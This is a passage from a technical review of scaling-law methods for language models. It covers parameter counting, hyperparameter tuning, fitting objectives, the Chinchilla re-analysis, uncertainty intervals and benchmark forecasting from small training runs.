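Pearce and Song call the counting error the main cause, but in Porian and colleagues' sequence of corrections it accounts for 0.13 of a total drop of 0.34. Much of this difference comes from the starting point. Kaplan and colleagues' published 0.73 already includes a correction for batch size, and their uncorrected figure was 0.88. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned optimizer but restored the old count and warm-up, they got 0.717, so those two errors are enough to explain the gap between 0.73 and 0.50. Pearce and Song did not examine the warm-up.

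Lourie and colleagues seem to disagree with both papers, because they compared six ways of counting parameters and all six gave a reasonable scaling law. But they were forecasting loss, and a design can get the best model size badly wrong while its loss curve looks fine. In Porian and colleagues' plots of loss against compute, the first and last setups in the table nearly coincide because two errors happened to cancel. The long warm-up and large batches raised the loss of small models, while leaving a layer out of the compute count made their compute look smaller.

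### Tuning the hyperparameters

Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before a run, such as the learning rate and the batch size. Their best values change with model size, so a ladder needs a rule for setting them. One approach is to forecast the best values. *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (2026) assumes that each best value follows c·N^p·D^q and estimates the three constants from small runs. The alternative is to rescale the model's internals so that the same settings stay best at every size.

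Porian and colleagues fitted power laws in N for the learning rate and batch size, using models of up to 108 million parameters. Small batches gave poor results at first because a third setting, β₂, was too low. β₂ controls how heavily the optimizer smooths its running estimate of how large the adjustments should be. They had kept it at 0.95, but small batches needed at least 0.99. The search used 2.04 × 10^20 FLOP, more than the 1.54 × 10^20 used by a complete scaling experiment. In hindsight, they think models of up to 57 million parameters would have been enough, which would have taken a fourteenth of the compute.

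Lourie and colleagues go further and argue that tuning matters more than any other part of the design. Other researchers had found scaling laws unreliable when they came from models of 100 million parameters or fewer. Lourie and colleagues fitted theirs to models of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, used 67 and 134 million to make decisions along the way, and tested the result at 268 million. That is an extrapolation factor of about 64. At each of the four smallest sizes they trained more than 800 models with random settings for seven hyperparameters, then checked how the law would have looked if they had run fewer:

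| Configurations per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible law |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate |
| 64 | A clear law that extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | An accurate law |

With the full search, the typical error at 268 million parameters was about 0.0045 bits per character, a measure of loss that doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens.

Their search used 256 runs, but it let the learning rate range from 0.00001 to 0.1. A developer who already knows roughly where the good values lie should need far fewer runs. Porian and colleagues were able to use a grid search instead.

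Lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the squared error of the forecast by 98%. Porian and colleagues found that lowering the rate hardly affected the best model size but reduced the loss substantially, and by more as compute grew. A developer who wants to forecast the loss of a run that will end with a low learning rate should lower it at the end of the small runs too.

Small models are harder to tune because good settings are rarer. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The chance that four random configurations all miss that range is therefore 72% at the smaller size and 27% at the larger.

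Lourie and colleagues also estimated how many independent directions in the space of settings affect the loss near its minimum. They call this the effective number of hyperparameters, γ, and found that it fell to one as models grew. If random search draws M configurations near the optimum, the lowest loss among them exceeds the minimum by an amount proportional to M^(−2/γ). They calculated that matching the precision of 100 runs at γ = 2 takes about 14 runs at γ = 1 and about 860 at γ = 3. They could not find a formula for how the whole loss surface changes with model size, so they tuned each size separately.

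### Dividing a compute budget among the sizes

Lourie and colleagues turn these results into a rule for how many runs to make at each size. It starts from a straight line fitted on logarithmic axes. If u_j is the logarithm of the j-th of K sizes, ū is their average and u* is the target, the forecast is a weighted sum of the measured log losses, with weights

h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū) / Σ(u_k − ū)²

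When a least-squares line is fitted to the losses of four evenly spaced model sizes, the forecast one step beyond them is a weighted sum of those losses, with weights of −½, 0, ½ and 1 from smallest to largest. Poor tuning always makes a loss too high, so poor tuning of the smallest model makes the forecast too low, because its weight is negative. The weights add up to 1, so if poor tuning raises every loss by the same amount, the forecast rises by only that amount. Uneven tuning tilts the line, and a developer who tries the same few configurations at every size will usually tune the small models worst.

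Suppose that a run at size j costs c_j and that M_j runs leave a tuning error of A_j·M_j^(−2/γ_j), where A_j is a constant. Lourie and colleagues minimize the sum of these errors, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, for a fixed total cost. The solution is

M_j = (2|h_j|A_j / (γ_j λ c_j))^(γ_j/(γ_j+2))

where λ takes whatever value makes the runs add up to the budget. The table applies the rule to a budget of roughly 980 units, where one run at the smallest size costs one unit. Each size is twice the one before, A_j is the same throughout, and γ is 2 for the two smaller sizes and 1 for the two larger.

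| Size | Cost of one run | Weight | Runs | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 | −½ | 126 | 13% |
| 2× | 4 | 0 | 1 | under 1% |
| 4× | 16 | ½ | 13 | 21% |
| 8× | 64 | 1 | 10 | 65% |

Most of the runs go to the smallest size and most of the compute to the largest, which seems sensible. The second row is a poor guide, though. Its weight is zero only because the target is exactly one step away; for a target two steps away, the weights are −0.8, −0.1, 0.6 and 1.3. More seriously, the derivation leaves out the irreducible loss, which makes the curve bend, and a forecaster needs good measurements in the middle of the range to see that bend. The rule also ignores random noise between runs, and Lourie and colleagues have not yet tried it.

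### Random seeds and the held-out run

A seed determines a model's random starting parameters and the order in which it sees the text. Lourie and colleagues used one fixed set of seeds throughout and used their compute to test different settings, so their experiments give little guidance on how many seeds a ladder needs. A developer can measure the noise between seeds with the smallest models, since five repeats at 4 million parameters take less than a tenth of the compute of one run at 34 million. Averaging the results of four seeds halves the random error, which helps most at the largest size in the fit because that size has the largest weight.

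Repeats also help keep lucky results from biasing the fitted curve. If 20 configurations are equally good, the best result among them will typically be about 1.9 standard deviations better than their true average, just by chance. Training the best configuration again with new seeds, and fitting the curve to those results instead, removes this bias.

The largest run the budget allows is the best one to hold out, because holding out a middle size only tests interpolation. Porian and colleagues held out a model with 901 million parameters, trained with 8 × 10^19 FLOP, using the size and settings that their own laws recommended. Its loss, 2.943, fell within the predicted trend. This was a milder test than the one at 268 million parameters, because the extrapolation factor was only about 3. Using separate sizes to make decisions, as Lourie and colleagues did, is also worthwhile because it keeps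 the final test untouched.

### A test case: where to put the normalization layers

Normalization layers keep the numbers inside a network to a similar scale. The original transformer, the architecture behind most language models, applied them after each block's output had been added to its input (post-norm). Later designs moved them to the start of the block (pre-norm), and the field took nearly three years to settle on this change. Lourie and colleagues asked whether small runs could have shown which placement was better. They trained models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, fitted scaling laws to the two smaller sizes and checked them on the largest. They tried 128 random configurations per size for pre-norm. Post-norm was harder to tune, so they tried about 512 at each of the two smaller sizes. All of these runs together used about as much compute as training five models with a billion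 parameters each.

Pre-norm had a lower loss than post-norm over the tested range. As pre-norm models grew, good configurations became much more common, whereas many post-norm runs still ended at the same poor loss. Both designs had the same benchmark accuracy at a given loss, so comparing losses was fair.

Beyond the tested range, pre-norm stays ahead if both designs are assumed to have the same irreducible loss, but if each has its own, the fitted curves cross and post-norm eventually overtakes it. Estimates of the irreducible loss from runs this small are too unstable to show which assumption is right. Lourie and colleagues favour pre-norm after weighing all the evidence, including how hard post-norm was to tune. Their conclusion is reasonable, but they knew the right answer beforehand, so a question that is still open would be a better test of the method.

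### Signs of a badly designed ladder

A neat straight line is no guarantee of a good design. Porian and colleagues' copy of the older setup produced the wrong exponent with an R² of 0.999, slightly better than the 0.997 of the corrected version. These signs are more useful:

| What the data show | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The lowest loss in an isoFLOP sweep is at the smallest or largest model | The sweep doesn't reach the minimum |
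| At small budgets, the best number of tokens is close to the length of the warm-up | The warm-up is too long |
| The best number of tokens per parameter changes enormously with the budget | The count, warm-up or batch size is wrong for small models |
| The exponent moves when the developer drops the smallest size | Small models are poorly tuned, or the formula should bend |
| The best loss keeps falling as the developer tries more settings | The search is too short |
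| The best setting is at the edge of the search | The search is too narrow |
| Good settings don't become more common as models grow | The settings may not carry over to the target run |

A grid that is too coarse is harder to spot. A post on the blog lucaslingle describes fitting the best learning rate against the amount of data. The slope seemed to differ between model sizes, which would rule out a single formula for all of them. The difference could also have been due to rounding, since the best value on a coarse grid can only move in large jumps. The post describes a plan to repeat the search with a grid twice as fine.

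Very short runs may also lie off the curve. Lourie and colleagues dropped the two shortest of their eight training lengths because this improved the forecasts at 67 and 134 million parameters. They could do so safely because they kept the test at 268 million separate and reported dropping the runs. Readers often can't check such choices, because most of the more than 50 papers reviewed in *(Mis)Fitting* leave out details needed to reproduce the fit.

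## Fitting the curve and stating the uncertainty

Once the small runs are finished, the forecaster fits a formula to their model sizes, token counts and losses by choosing its constants. The Chinchilla formula has only five constants, but fits that match the small runs about equally well can still give quite different forecasts for a large run. The difference often comes from choices that papers mention only in an appendix, if at all.

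### What the fit minimizes

For each run, the forecaster compares the loss that the formula predicts, L̂, with the measured loss L. The usual measure of the error is the residual

r = ln L̂ − ln L

The logarithms make this a relative error, so r = 0.01 means that the prediction is about 1% too high, whether the loss is 5 or 2. The simplest objective is the sum of the squared residuals, but squaring gives a lot of influence to runs that went wrong. A run that is off by 5% counts 100 times as much as one that is off by 0.5%. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore used the Huber loss:

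Huber(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) otherwise

With the Huber loss threshold δ set to 0.001, the penalty for errors above 0.1% grows only in proportion to the error. A run that is off by 5% therefore counts about 11 times as much as one that is off by 0.5%.

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fitted the formula to the same 217 Chinchilla runs with several objectives. Squared error on the raw loss gave E = 1.91 and β = 0.46, squared error on the logarithm gave 1.89 and 0.44, and a Huber version gave 1.83 and 0.41. Changing only the objective moved the estimated floor, E, by 0.08.

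The best objective depends on how the noise varies with scale. Squared error on the raw loss is right if random variation in loss is equally large at every scale, and squared error on its logarithm is better if the variation is proportional to the loss. Czech and colleagues found no strong evidence that the noise changed with compute in most of the six real experiments they examined, which favours the raw loss. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, prefer the logarithm because, in their experience, it gave smaller extrapolation errors. Until this is settled, a forecaster can fit both ways and count the difference between the results as part of the uncertainty.

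### Finding the best constants

The objective has many local minima, and an optimizer can stop at one that isn't the lowest. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore ran the optimizer repeatedly, from a grid of 4,500 starting combinations of constants, and kept the best fit.

The valleys are also very flat in some directions. If A and α rise together, the parameter term A/N^α barely changes over the range of the small runs. In an example with artificial data, Czech and colleagues found that the objective curved about 3.5 × 10^11 times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its flattest. The flattest directions were almost entirely changes in A and B. An optimizer can therefore stop because the exponents have settled, while A and B are still far from their best values.

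Their remedy uses the fact that the formula is linear in E, A and B once α and β are fixed. Ordinary least squares then gives the best E, A and B exactly, so the optimizer only has to search over the two exponents. In the same example, this reduces the ratio of curvatures to about 11. It also makes the search much denser, because 1,024 starting points cover 32 values of each exponent, compared with four values of each parameter when all five are searched together. On noisy artificial data, the worst error in the exponent for model size was 34% with this method, 44% with the standard Chinchilla procedure and 296% with a single random starting point. The method requires squared error on the raw loss, so it doesn't work directly with the Huber loss on logarithms.

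### Which runs and checkpoints to use

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, gathered the losses of 485 published models from more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. For each family they left out the largest size, fitted the Chinchilla formula to the smaller ones, and measured the percentage error in the largest model's loss. Assuming that the largest model would do no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18%, while the best scaling laws typically got within about 4%.

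Choshen and colleagues consider a 4% error about the best anyone should expect, because changing only the random seed can move the loss by up to 3.5%. But their data came from many laboratories with different practices, and Marin's forecasts have been much closer using one carefully controlled recipe.

Their most useful finding is that fits were considerably better when they used checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, from most of each run instead of only the end. Leaving out the start of training, when the loss is erratic, also helped. For some families, including OPT and Pythia, excluding the first 10 billion tokens reduced the error from above 15% to between 4% and 10%.

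The usual objection to using checkpoints is that their loss is higher than that of a finished run of the same length, because the learning rate is still high. Lourie and colleagues seem to support this objection, since they found that lowering the rate removed nearly all of their squared error, but they were aiming for accuracy to the third decimal place. Unfinished checkpoints are probably good enough for a forecast within 5%, while a forecast within 1% needs finished runs, or checkpoints that the developer has trained a little further with a falling learning rate. Checkpoints from the same run also share its seed and its mistakes, so twenty of them provide much less information than twenty runs.

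Models closer in size to the target generally gave better forecasts, but a single odd model could spoil the fit, as Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model did. Choshen and colleagues could not detect such models by leaving each one out in turn and predicting it from the rest. They recommend using at least five models, and prefer adding a new size to repeating a size with new seeds because a new size provides information about both scale and noise. With enough models, forecasts for a Pythia model 34 times larger were still reliable.

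They also tried borrowing A and α from another study, so that a new family needed only one training run. This predicted the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from checkpoints of a 1-billion model with an error below 1%. For the 175-billion OPT model, the error was 15% when predicting from a 30-billion model and 37% from an 8.7-billion one. The forecaster can avoid extrapolating over model size by training the target itself for about 30% of the planned run and extrapolating from there, but by then a large part of the money has been spent.

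### The Chinchilla re-analysis

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the original Chinchilla constants by minimizing the average, rather than the sum, of the Huber penalties over their runs. The average was so small that it triggered the fitting program's stopping rule before the program reached the minimum. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed this after Besiroglu and colleagues published the first version of their re-analysis.

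Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 runs and excluded five from their main fit. These five models were trained on very little text, fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and had losses up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute. The table shows the constants, with standard errors in brackets, and two losses calculated from the constants.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Re-analysis, 240 runs | Re-analysis, all 245 runs |
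|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) | 463 (145) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.02) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.05) |
| Loss, 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.53 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Loss, 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.92 | 1.97 | 2.01 |

All three sets of constants give the same loss for the smaller model, but their forecasts for Chinchilla, which took about 4,900 times as much compute, differ by up to 0.09. Restoring five dropped runs changes the Chinchilla forecast by almost as much as repairing the optimizer did. A forecaster should therefore write down the rule for dropping runs before learning the target model's loss.

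The rounding mattered most for β, which the paper printed as 0.28 instead of 0.2849. That makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. At Chinchilla's scale, the fitted formula also gave an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the paper's other two methods gave about 20, which suggested that something was wrong. The corrected constants agree with the 20, but the estimate is imprecise. At 10^26 FLOP and above, Besiroglu and colleagues find anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter consistent with their fit.

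The published uncertainty was also wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent a, which describes how the best model size grows with compute, between 0.454 and 0.455. They used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the original runs, with repeats allowed, and refits the formula to see how much the answer varies. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to 4,000 such samples and got a standard error of 0.018, which makes an 80% interval about 0.05 wide. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval fifty times narrower would have required about 600,000 runs. Hoffmann and colleagues had fewer than 500.

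The same early stopping made the interval narrow. Each refit barely moved from its starting point, so the answers hardly varied. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes an independent check that gave a width of 0.045. The check also reproduced the narrow interval by starting every refit from the solution already found. A forecaster can guard against this by restarting some refits from constants far from that solution and checking that they reach the same answer.

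### Fits that are equally good

Even if an optimizer finds the best-fitting constants, others that fit almost as well may extrapolate differently. Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a way to find all such fits for a given formula. They rewrite the formula so that raising any constant can only raise the predicted losses of the small runs. They then take a box of possible constants, meaning a range for each constant, and the predictions at its lowest and highest corners bound every prediction inside it. If even the most favourable predictions within those bounds would fit worse than a solution they have already found, they discard the box. Otherwise they split it and repeat. A similar search finds the highest and lowest forecasts among all fits within a chosen distance of the best.

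Two fits to an artificial ladder, both within 1% of the minimum penalty, differed by a factor of 75 in the compute they predicted would be needed to reach a given loss, at 300 times the range of the data. Mlodozeniec and Frei then fitted four published ladders, using a grid much like the standard one, and searched for other fits at least as good as each result. The predictions from these fits differed by factors of 14 to 146.

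The factors make the disagreement look worse than it is, because near the floor a small difference in loss corresponds to a lot of compute. On the corrected Chinchilla curve, increasing compute 14-fold from 10^22 FLOP lowers the loss by only 0.12. Some of the disagreement also came from poor optimization, since the standard fits had penalties 2% to 180% above the minimum. One of the four ladders was the Marin project's Delphi, and its forecasts turned out well at 300 times the compute. So an ambiguous fit can still give the right answer, but the forecaster can't tell from the fit alone whether it will.

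When Choshen and colleagues fitted the formula's five constants to different model families, A rose with α, and B with β, so closely that three combinations of the constants accounted for more than 99% of the variation in all five. They suggest that the formula may need fewer constants. Another explanation is that the data can't separate A from α, so each fit produces one of many pairs of values that match the data about equally well.

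### Bias in isoFLOP fits

Instead of fitting all five constants, many developers fit a parabola to each isoFLOP sweep, with model size on a logarithmic scale, and take its lowest point as the best size. Czech and colleagues tested this method on artificial data with no noise. The estimated best size was exact when α and β were equal. When they differ, the true curve is steeper on one side, which shifts the parabola's lowest point away from the true minimum.

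The shift changes the recommended size by the same factor at every compute budget, so the fitted exponent is still correct. With the original Chinchilla exponents, the error was 0.3% when the sweep ran from half to twice the best size, and 4.1% when it ran from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best size. With α three times as large as β, fitting the widest sweep gave a token count 23% too low at 10^24 FLOP.

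Narrower sweeps reduce this error but are more sensitive to a wrong guess about where the best size lies, which the developer has to make before running the sweep. If the guess is off by the same factor at every budget, the exponent is again unaffected, but if it gets worse as compute grows, the exponent changes too, and the error increases with the distance of the extrapolation. Czech and colleagues see signs of off-centre and drifting sweeps in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek.

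At the budget of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the parabolas put the optimal number of tokens about 60% higher than a direct fit of the formula to the same data did. Training on that many tokens would waste an estimated 6.5% of the compute, or $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million. The two methods nearly agreed after off-centre points and sweeps with hardly any curvature were removed.

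The estimate assumes that the Chinchilla formula is correct. The bias matters much more for choosing a model size than for forecasting loss. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, wasting 6.5% of that budget raises the loss by about 0.001, so a developer could forecast the final run's loss almost perfectly and never notice that the model was the wrong size. The direct fit's estimates of the exponents also varied much less. Even under ideal conditions, with equal exponents and perfectly centred sweeps, the parabolas' estimates had about eight times the variance.

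### Choosing between formulas

So far the formula itself has been fixed. As the earlier comparison with a straight line showed, rival formulas can nearly coincide over the small runs and then separate. An invented example shows which extra run would tell them apart. Let x be compute relative to the smallest run, and suppose that the true loss is

L = 1.8 + 1.2·x^(−0.15)

The forecaster has runs at x = 1, 10 and 100 and wants to predict the loss at x = 10,000. The table compares the true curve with a pure power law that matches it at x = 1 and x = 100, and with a power law whose slope changes at x = 10.

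| x | Formula with a floor | Pure power law | Power law with a bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.50 | 3.35 | 3.40 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.65 | 2.68 | 2.65 |
| 100 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 1,000 | 2.23 | 2.15 | 2.18 |
| 10,000 | 2.10 | 1.92 | 1.97 |

The pure power law is off by 0.03 at x = 10. A least-squares fit to all three runs would be off by about 0.02 at most and have an R² above 0.99, but its forecast at x = 10,000 would be too low by nearly 0.2. The bent power law fits all three runs exactly, and its forecast there is still off by 0.13. A good fit over this range is therefore no reason to prefer any of the three curves.

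More runs between 1 and 100 would help little, because the formulas predict nearly the same values there. A run at x = 1,000 takes a tenth of the target's compute, and at that point the predictions of the floor and the pure power law differ by 0.08. If repeated runs vary by about 0.01, this run is enough to choose between those two and probably enough to rule out the bend.

The predictions of the floor formula and the pure power law differ even more at x = 0.1, and a run there would take a thousandth of the compute of the largest run so far. But bad tuning raises a small model's loss. A loss of 3.35 would be strong evidence against the floor formula, while a loss of 3.50 could mean either that the formula is right or that the learning rate was wrong.

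The last column is a simple case of a broken power law, a formula made of several power-law segments with smooth bends between them. On logarithmic axes, its slope stays constant after a bend, whereas a floor makes the slope keep shrinking. The extra constants let it describe curves that the Chinchilla formula can't. But small runs contain no information about a bend at larger scales, so the extra constants help mainly when the bend is already in the data.

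Repeated text calls for a different change. The Chinchilla formula has only one quantity for data, so it can't distinguish a billion tokens seen twenty times from 20 billion fresh ones. A formula from 2026 separates the total number of training tokens, T, from the number of different ones, D:

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The first two terms of h account for too few parameters and too little training, and the third accounts for overfitting, where a model memorizes its training text and does worse on new text. With plenty of fresh text, h is small and the third term is negligible, so the formula reduces to Chinchilla's and you can't distinguish the two with an ordinary ladder.

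They differ when text is scarce. As the amount of text shrinks, the Chinchilla loss grows without limit, while the new formula levels off at L₀. The new formula also implies that a model can be too big for its data. For fixed T and D, the loss is lowest when

N^(α+γ) = aα·D^δ/(cγ)

and rises for anything larger, whereas in the Chinchilla formula more parameters always help. A developer could test this by training several sizes on the same small body of text, repeated the same number of times, and checking whether the largest models do worse.

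### Stating the uncertainty

A forecast needs an interval, and the common methods cover different errors.

| Method | What produces the interval | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Refits to resampled runs | A wrong formula, or a fault shared by all the runs |
| Envelope of near-equal fits | All constants that fit almost as well as the best | A wrong formula, and noise in the runs |
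| Spread across formulas | One forecast from each plausible formula | Formulas that nobody thought of |
| Bayesian model | Assumptions about likely curves, updated with the runs | Curves that the assumptions make very unlikely |
| Conformal interval | The size of earlier forecast errors | Anything that makes the new error different in kind |

In the invented example, if the runs had little noise, a bootstrap of the pure power law would give a narrow interval around 1.91, far from the true value of 2.10. If the runs include checkpoints, the forecaster should resample whole runs, because resampling checkpoints separately would make the interval too narrow. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same formula to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, the curves agreed near the data but had very different floors. Comparing fits in this way shows the uncertainty in the floor, provided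 the formula includes one.

Reporting the spread of predictions across formulas is the simplest protection against choosing the wrong formula. The spread has no probability attached, and neither does the envelope of near-equal fits, whose width depends on the tolerance the forecaster picks. For the invented ladder, the forecaster could report 2.10 from the formula with a floor and 1.92 from the one without, each with its own bootstrap interval. Averaging them into 2.01 ± 0.09 would hide that one extra run could decide between them.

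A Bayesian forecast produces probabilities. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes a neural network that takes the first part of a scaling curve and returns a distribution over the rest. The network relies on a prior designed for scaling curves, which specifies how likely different shapes are before taking the data into account. With only a few small runs, the prior largely determines the width of the forecast interval.

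Conformal prediction instead sets the interval's width from past errors. The forecaster fits a formula, sets aside n other runs, and records how far the formula misses each one on the logarithmic scale. For a 90% interval, the forecaster sorts these errors from smallest to largest and uses the one at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, as the margin. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, presented at ICML in 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi tested this method on simulated data resembling the Pythia models. Standard 95% intervals from least squares contained the results at larger scales only 61% of the time. Conformal intervals with a 90% target were wider and contained them 89.7% of the time.

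The usual guarantee for this method assumes that the new error is drawn from the same population as the recorded ones, which is doubtful for an extrapolation. In the invented example, the power law misses the three small runs by less than 1%. Calibrating on further runs in that range would also give a margin of about 1%, but the real error at x = 10,000 is 9%. The recorded errors therefore have to come from comparable extrapolations, such as forecasts of runs a hundred times larger than the fitted ones. A 90% interval needs at least nine such errors, and few developers have made that many comparable forecasts with similar recipes.

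## Predicting benchmark scores from small runs

A developer who has correctly forecast a large run's loss still doesn't know how many benchmark questions the model will get right. Published methods for forecasting benchmark scores have missed by as little as a small fraction of a point and by more than 30 points, and researchers disagree about how predictable the scores are. Much of the disagreement comes from their using different benchmarks and different definitions of success.

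### Why accuracy is harder to forecast than loss

Suppose a small model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 5% and one of the wrong answers 60%. A larger model gives the same two answers 35% and 40%. The penalty for the right answer, −ln p, has dropped from 3.00 to 1.05, but the larger model still picks the wrong answer. A slightly better model gives them 39% and 36% and picks the right one. The probability of the right answer, a soft metric, rises at both steps, while accuracy, a hard metric, changes only at the second.

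Small runs can be informative about a benchmark even when they do no better than guessing on it. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using models built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer architecture. These models never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, but their loss on the right answers followed a smooth curve.

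Weak models may all score at the level of guessing, so their accuracy may not rise with size. Some benchmark questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, so even a perfect model would score less than 100%, and results from small runs don't show how much less.

Benchmarks with few questions tend to give noisier scores. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how much a 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy varied over its last ten checkpoints in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. The standard deviation was 0.95 points on OpenBookQA, which has 500 questions, and 0.10 points on the much larger MMLU. One remedy is to estimate each question's difficulty together with each model's ability. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that this makes scaling estimates steadier, especially on lower-quality benchmarks.

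The format of the questions matters too. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, put the MMLU questions to models in three ways:

| Format | Share of variation in loss explained by scale (R²) | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the letter of an answer | 0.28 | 82.0% |
| Continue with the text of an answer | 0.68 | 57.7% |
| See all the options, then give letter and text together | 0.61 | 81.3% |

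The format with the smoothest curve had by far the lowest accuracy. A forecaster who chooses it because it works well for the ladder of small models may predict a score that nobody will report. Bhagia and colleagues accepted this drawback and scored the text of each answer, because models only learn to choose letters well once they have several billion parameters.

### The two-step forecast

A two-step forecast starts with a soft metric, usually task loss, which is the model's loss on the text of the right answers, given the questions. Bhagia and colleagues measure task loss in bits per byte, which is much like bits per character, and fit the Chinchilla formula to it with new constants for each benchmark.

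The second step converts task loss into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

Accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the task loss, b is the accuracy of guessing, a + b is the maximum accuracy, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between b and a + b, and k is the steepness of the curve. Suppose b = 25%, a = 70%, L₀ = 0.9 and k = 6 on an invented benchmark. The table shows how predicted accuracy changes if the first step overestimates the loss by 3%.

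| True task loss | True accuracy | Forecast accuracy | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 28.3% | 27.6% | 0.7 |
| 1.2 | 34.9% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 60.0% | 57.2% | 2.8 |
| 0.6 | 85.1% | 84.1% | 1.0 |

The same relative error in loss causes four times as much error in the predicted score in the middle of the curve as at the bottom. Ladder models are often near the bottom, so checking the forecast on them makes it look more reliable than it is.

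The second step can fail even when the loss forecast is perfect. Suppose every model in the ladder has a task loss of 1.2 or more. A different sigmoid, with a = 50% and L₀ = 0.956, matches the first to within about half a point over that range, but at a loss of 0.6 it predicts 70% accuracy instead of 85%. Far from the ceiling, accuracy depends almost entirely on the product a·e^(kL₀), so the ladder can't distinguish a higher ceiling from a midpoint at a higher loss.

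Bhagia and colleagues constrained the fit by adding an artificial model with zero loss and 100% accuracy. Held and colleagues instead added a real 8-billion-parameter model of their own, then checked the curve on Llama 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2, which they had left out of the fit. Existing large models can provide the upper part of the curve if they have the same relation between loss and accuracy as the planned model.

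In 2024, Meta forecast Llama 3's accuracy on one benchmark, ARC-Challenge, in two steps. Its developers related training compute to the loss on right answers, then used a sigmoid to relate that loss to accuracy. This method required finding the best model size for each compute budget, which took many extra runs. Bhagia and colleagues later dropped that search and used a fixed ladder of small models to forecast several benchmarks.

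### The direct forecast

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, leave out the loss and fit accuracy to compute:

−ln Q = A/C^α

For multiple-choice tests, Q is the accuracy rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

Q = (accuracy − guessing)/(1 − guessing)

Suppose that guessing gives 25%, and that models score 40% at 10^20 FLOP and 55% at 10^21. Then Q, which rescales accuracy so that guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 1, rises from 0.2 to 0.4. This lowers −ln Q from 1.61 to 0.92, so ten times the compute multiplies −ln Q by 0.57. At 10^22 FLOP, −ln Q should be 0.52, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 70%, and at 10^23 the forecast is about 81%. The formula makes gains shrink as accuracy nears 100%, without a separate constant for the ceiling. If faulty questions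 keep the real ceiling well below 100%, the formula will eventually forecast too high a score. Krajewski and colleagues offer a version with one more constant for that case.

They estimated the guessing level by training ten tiny models, and excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above it from the fit because their scores were too noisy. The direct method therefore discards runs that a two-step forecast can still use. A second version of the formula replaces A/C^α with separate terms for parameters and tokens, so it still works when their ratio changes.

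### How large the errors were

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. They forecast the average error rate over 17 tasks from the ordinary loss on held-out web text, using an exponential curve:

Error rate = ε − k·e^(−γL)

This has the same shape as the lower part of a sigmoid. They fitted its three constants to six runs and forecast the results of a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. The extrapolation factor was about 24. (Their own figure of 20 compares the target with all the fitted runs together.)

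The forecast of the average error rate was off by 0.05% of the true value for models trained on the RedPajama collection, 0.14% for C4 and 2.94% for RefinedWeb. Forecasts for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short text, they were off by 26% to 82% of the true error rate. The 0.05% figure was also partly luck, since it rose to 10.64% when Gadre and colleagues left the largest of the six runs out of the fit.

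Bhagia and colleagues used a "ladder" of 16 small training runs to predict the benchmark scores of two larger models. The ladder had four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and four training lengths for each size. The targets were a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. They took about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder run, respectively. The whole ladder took less than 1% of the two targets' combined compute. Over eight tasks, the forecasts missed by an average of 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. On four of those tasks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, the errors were below 2 points for both targets.

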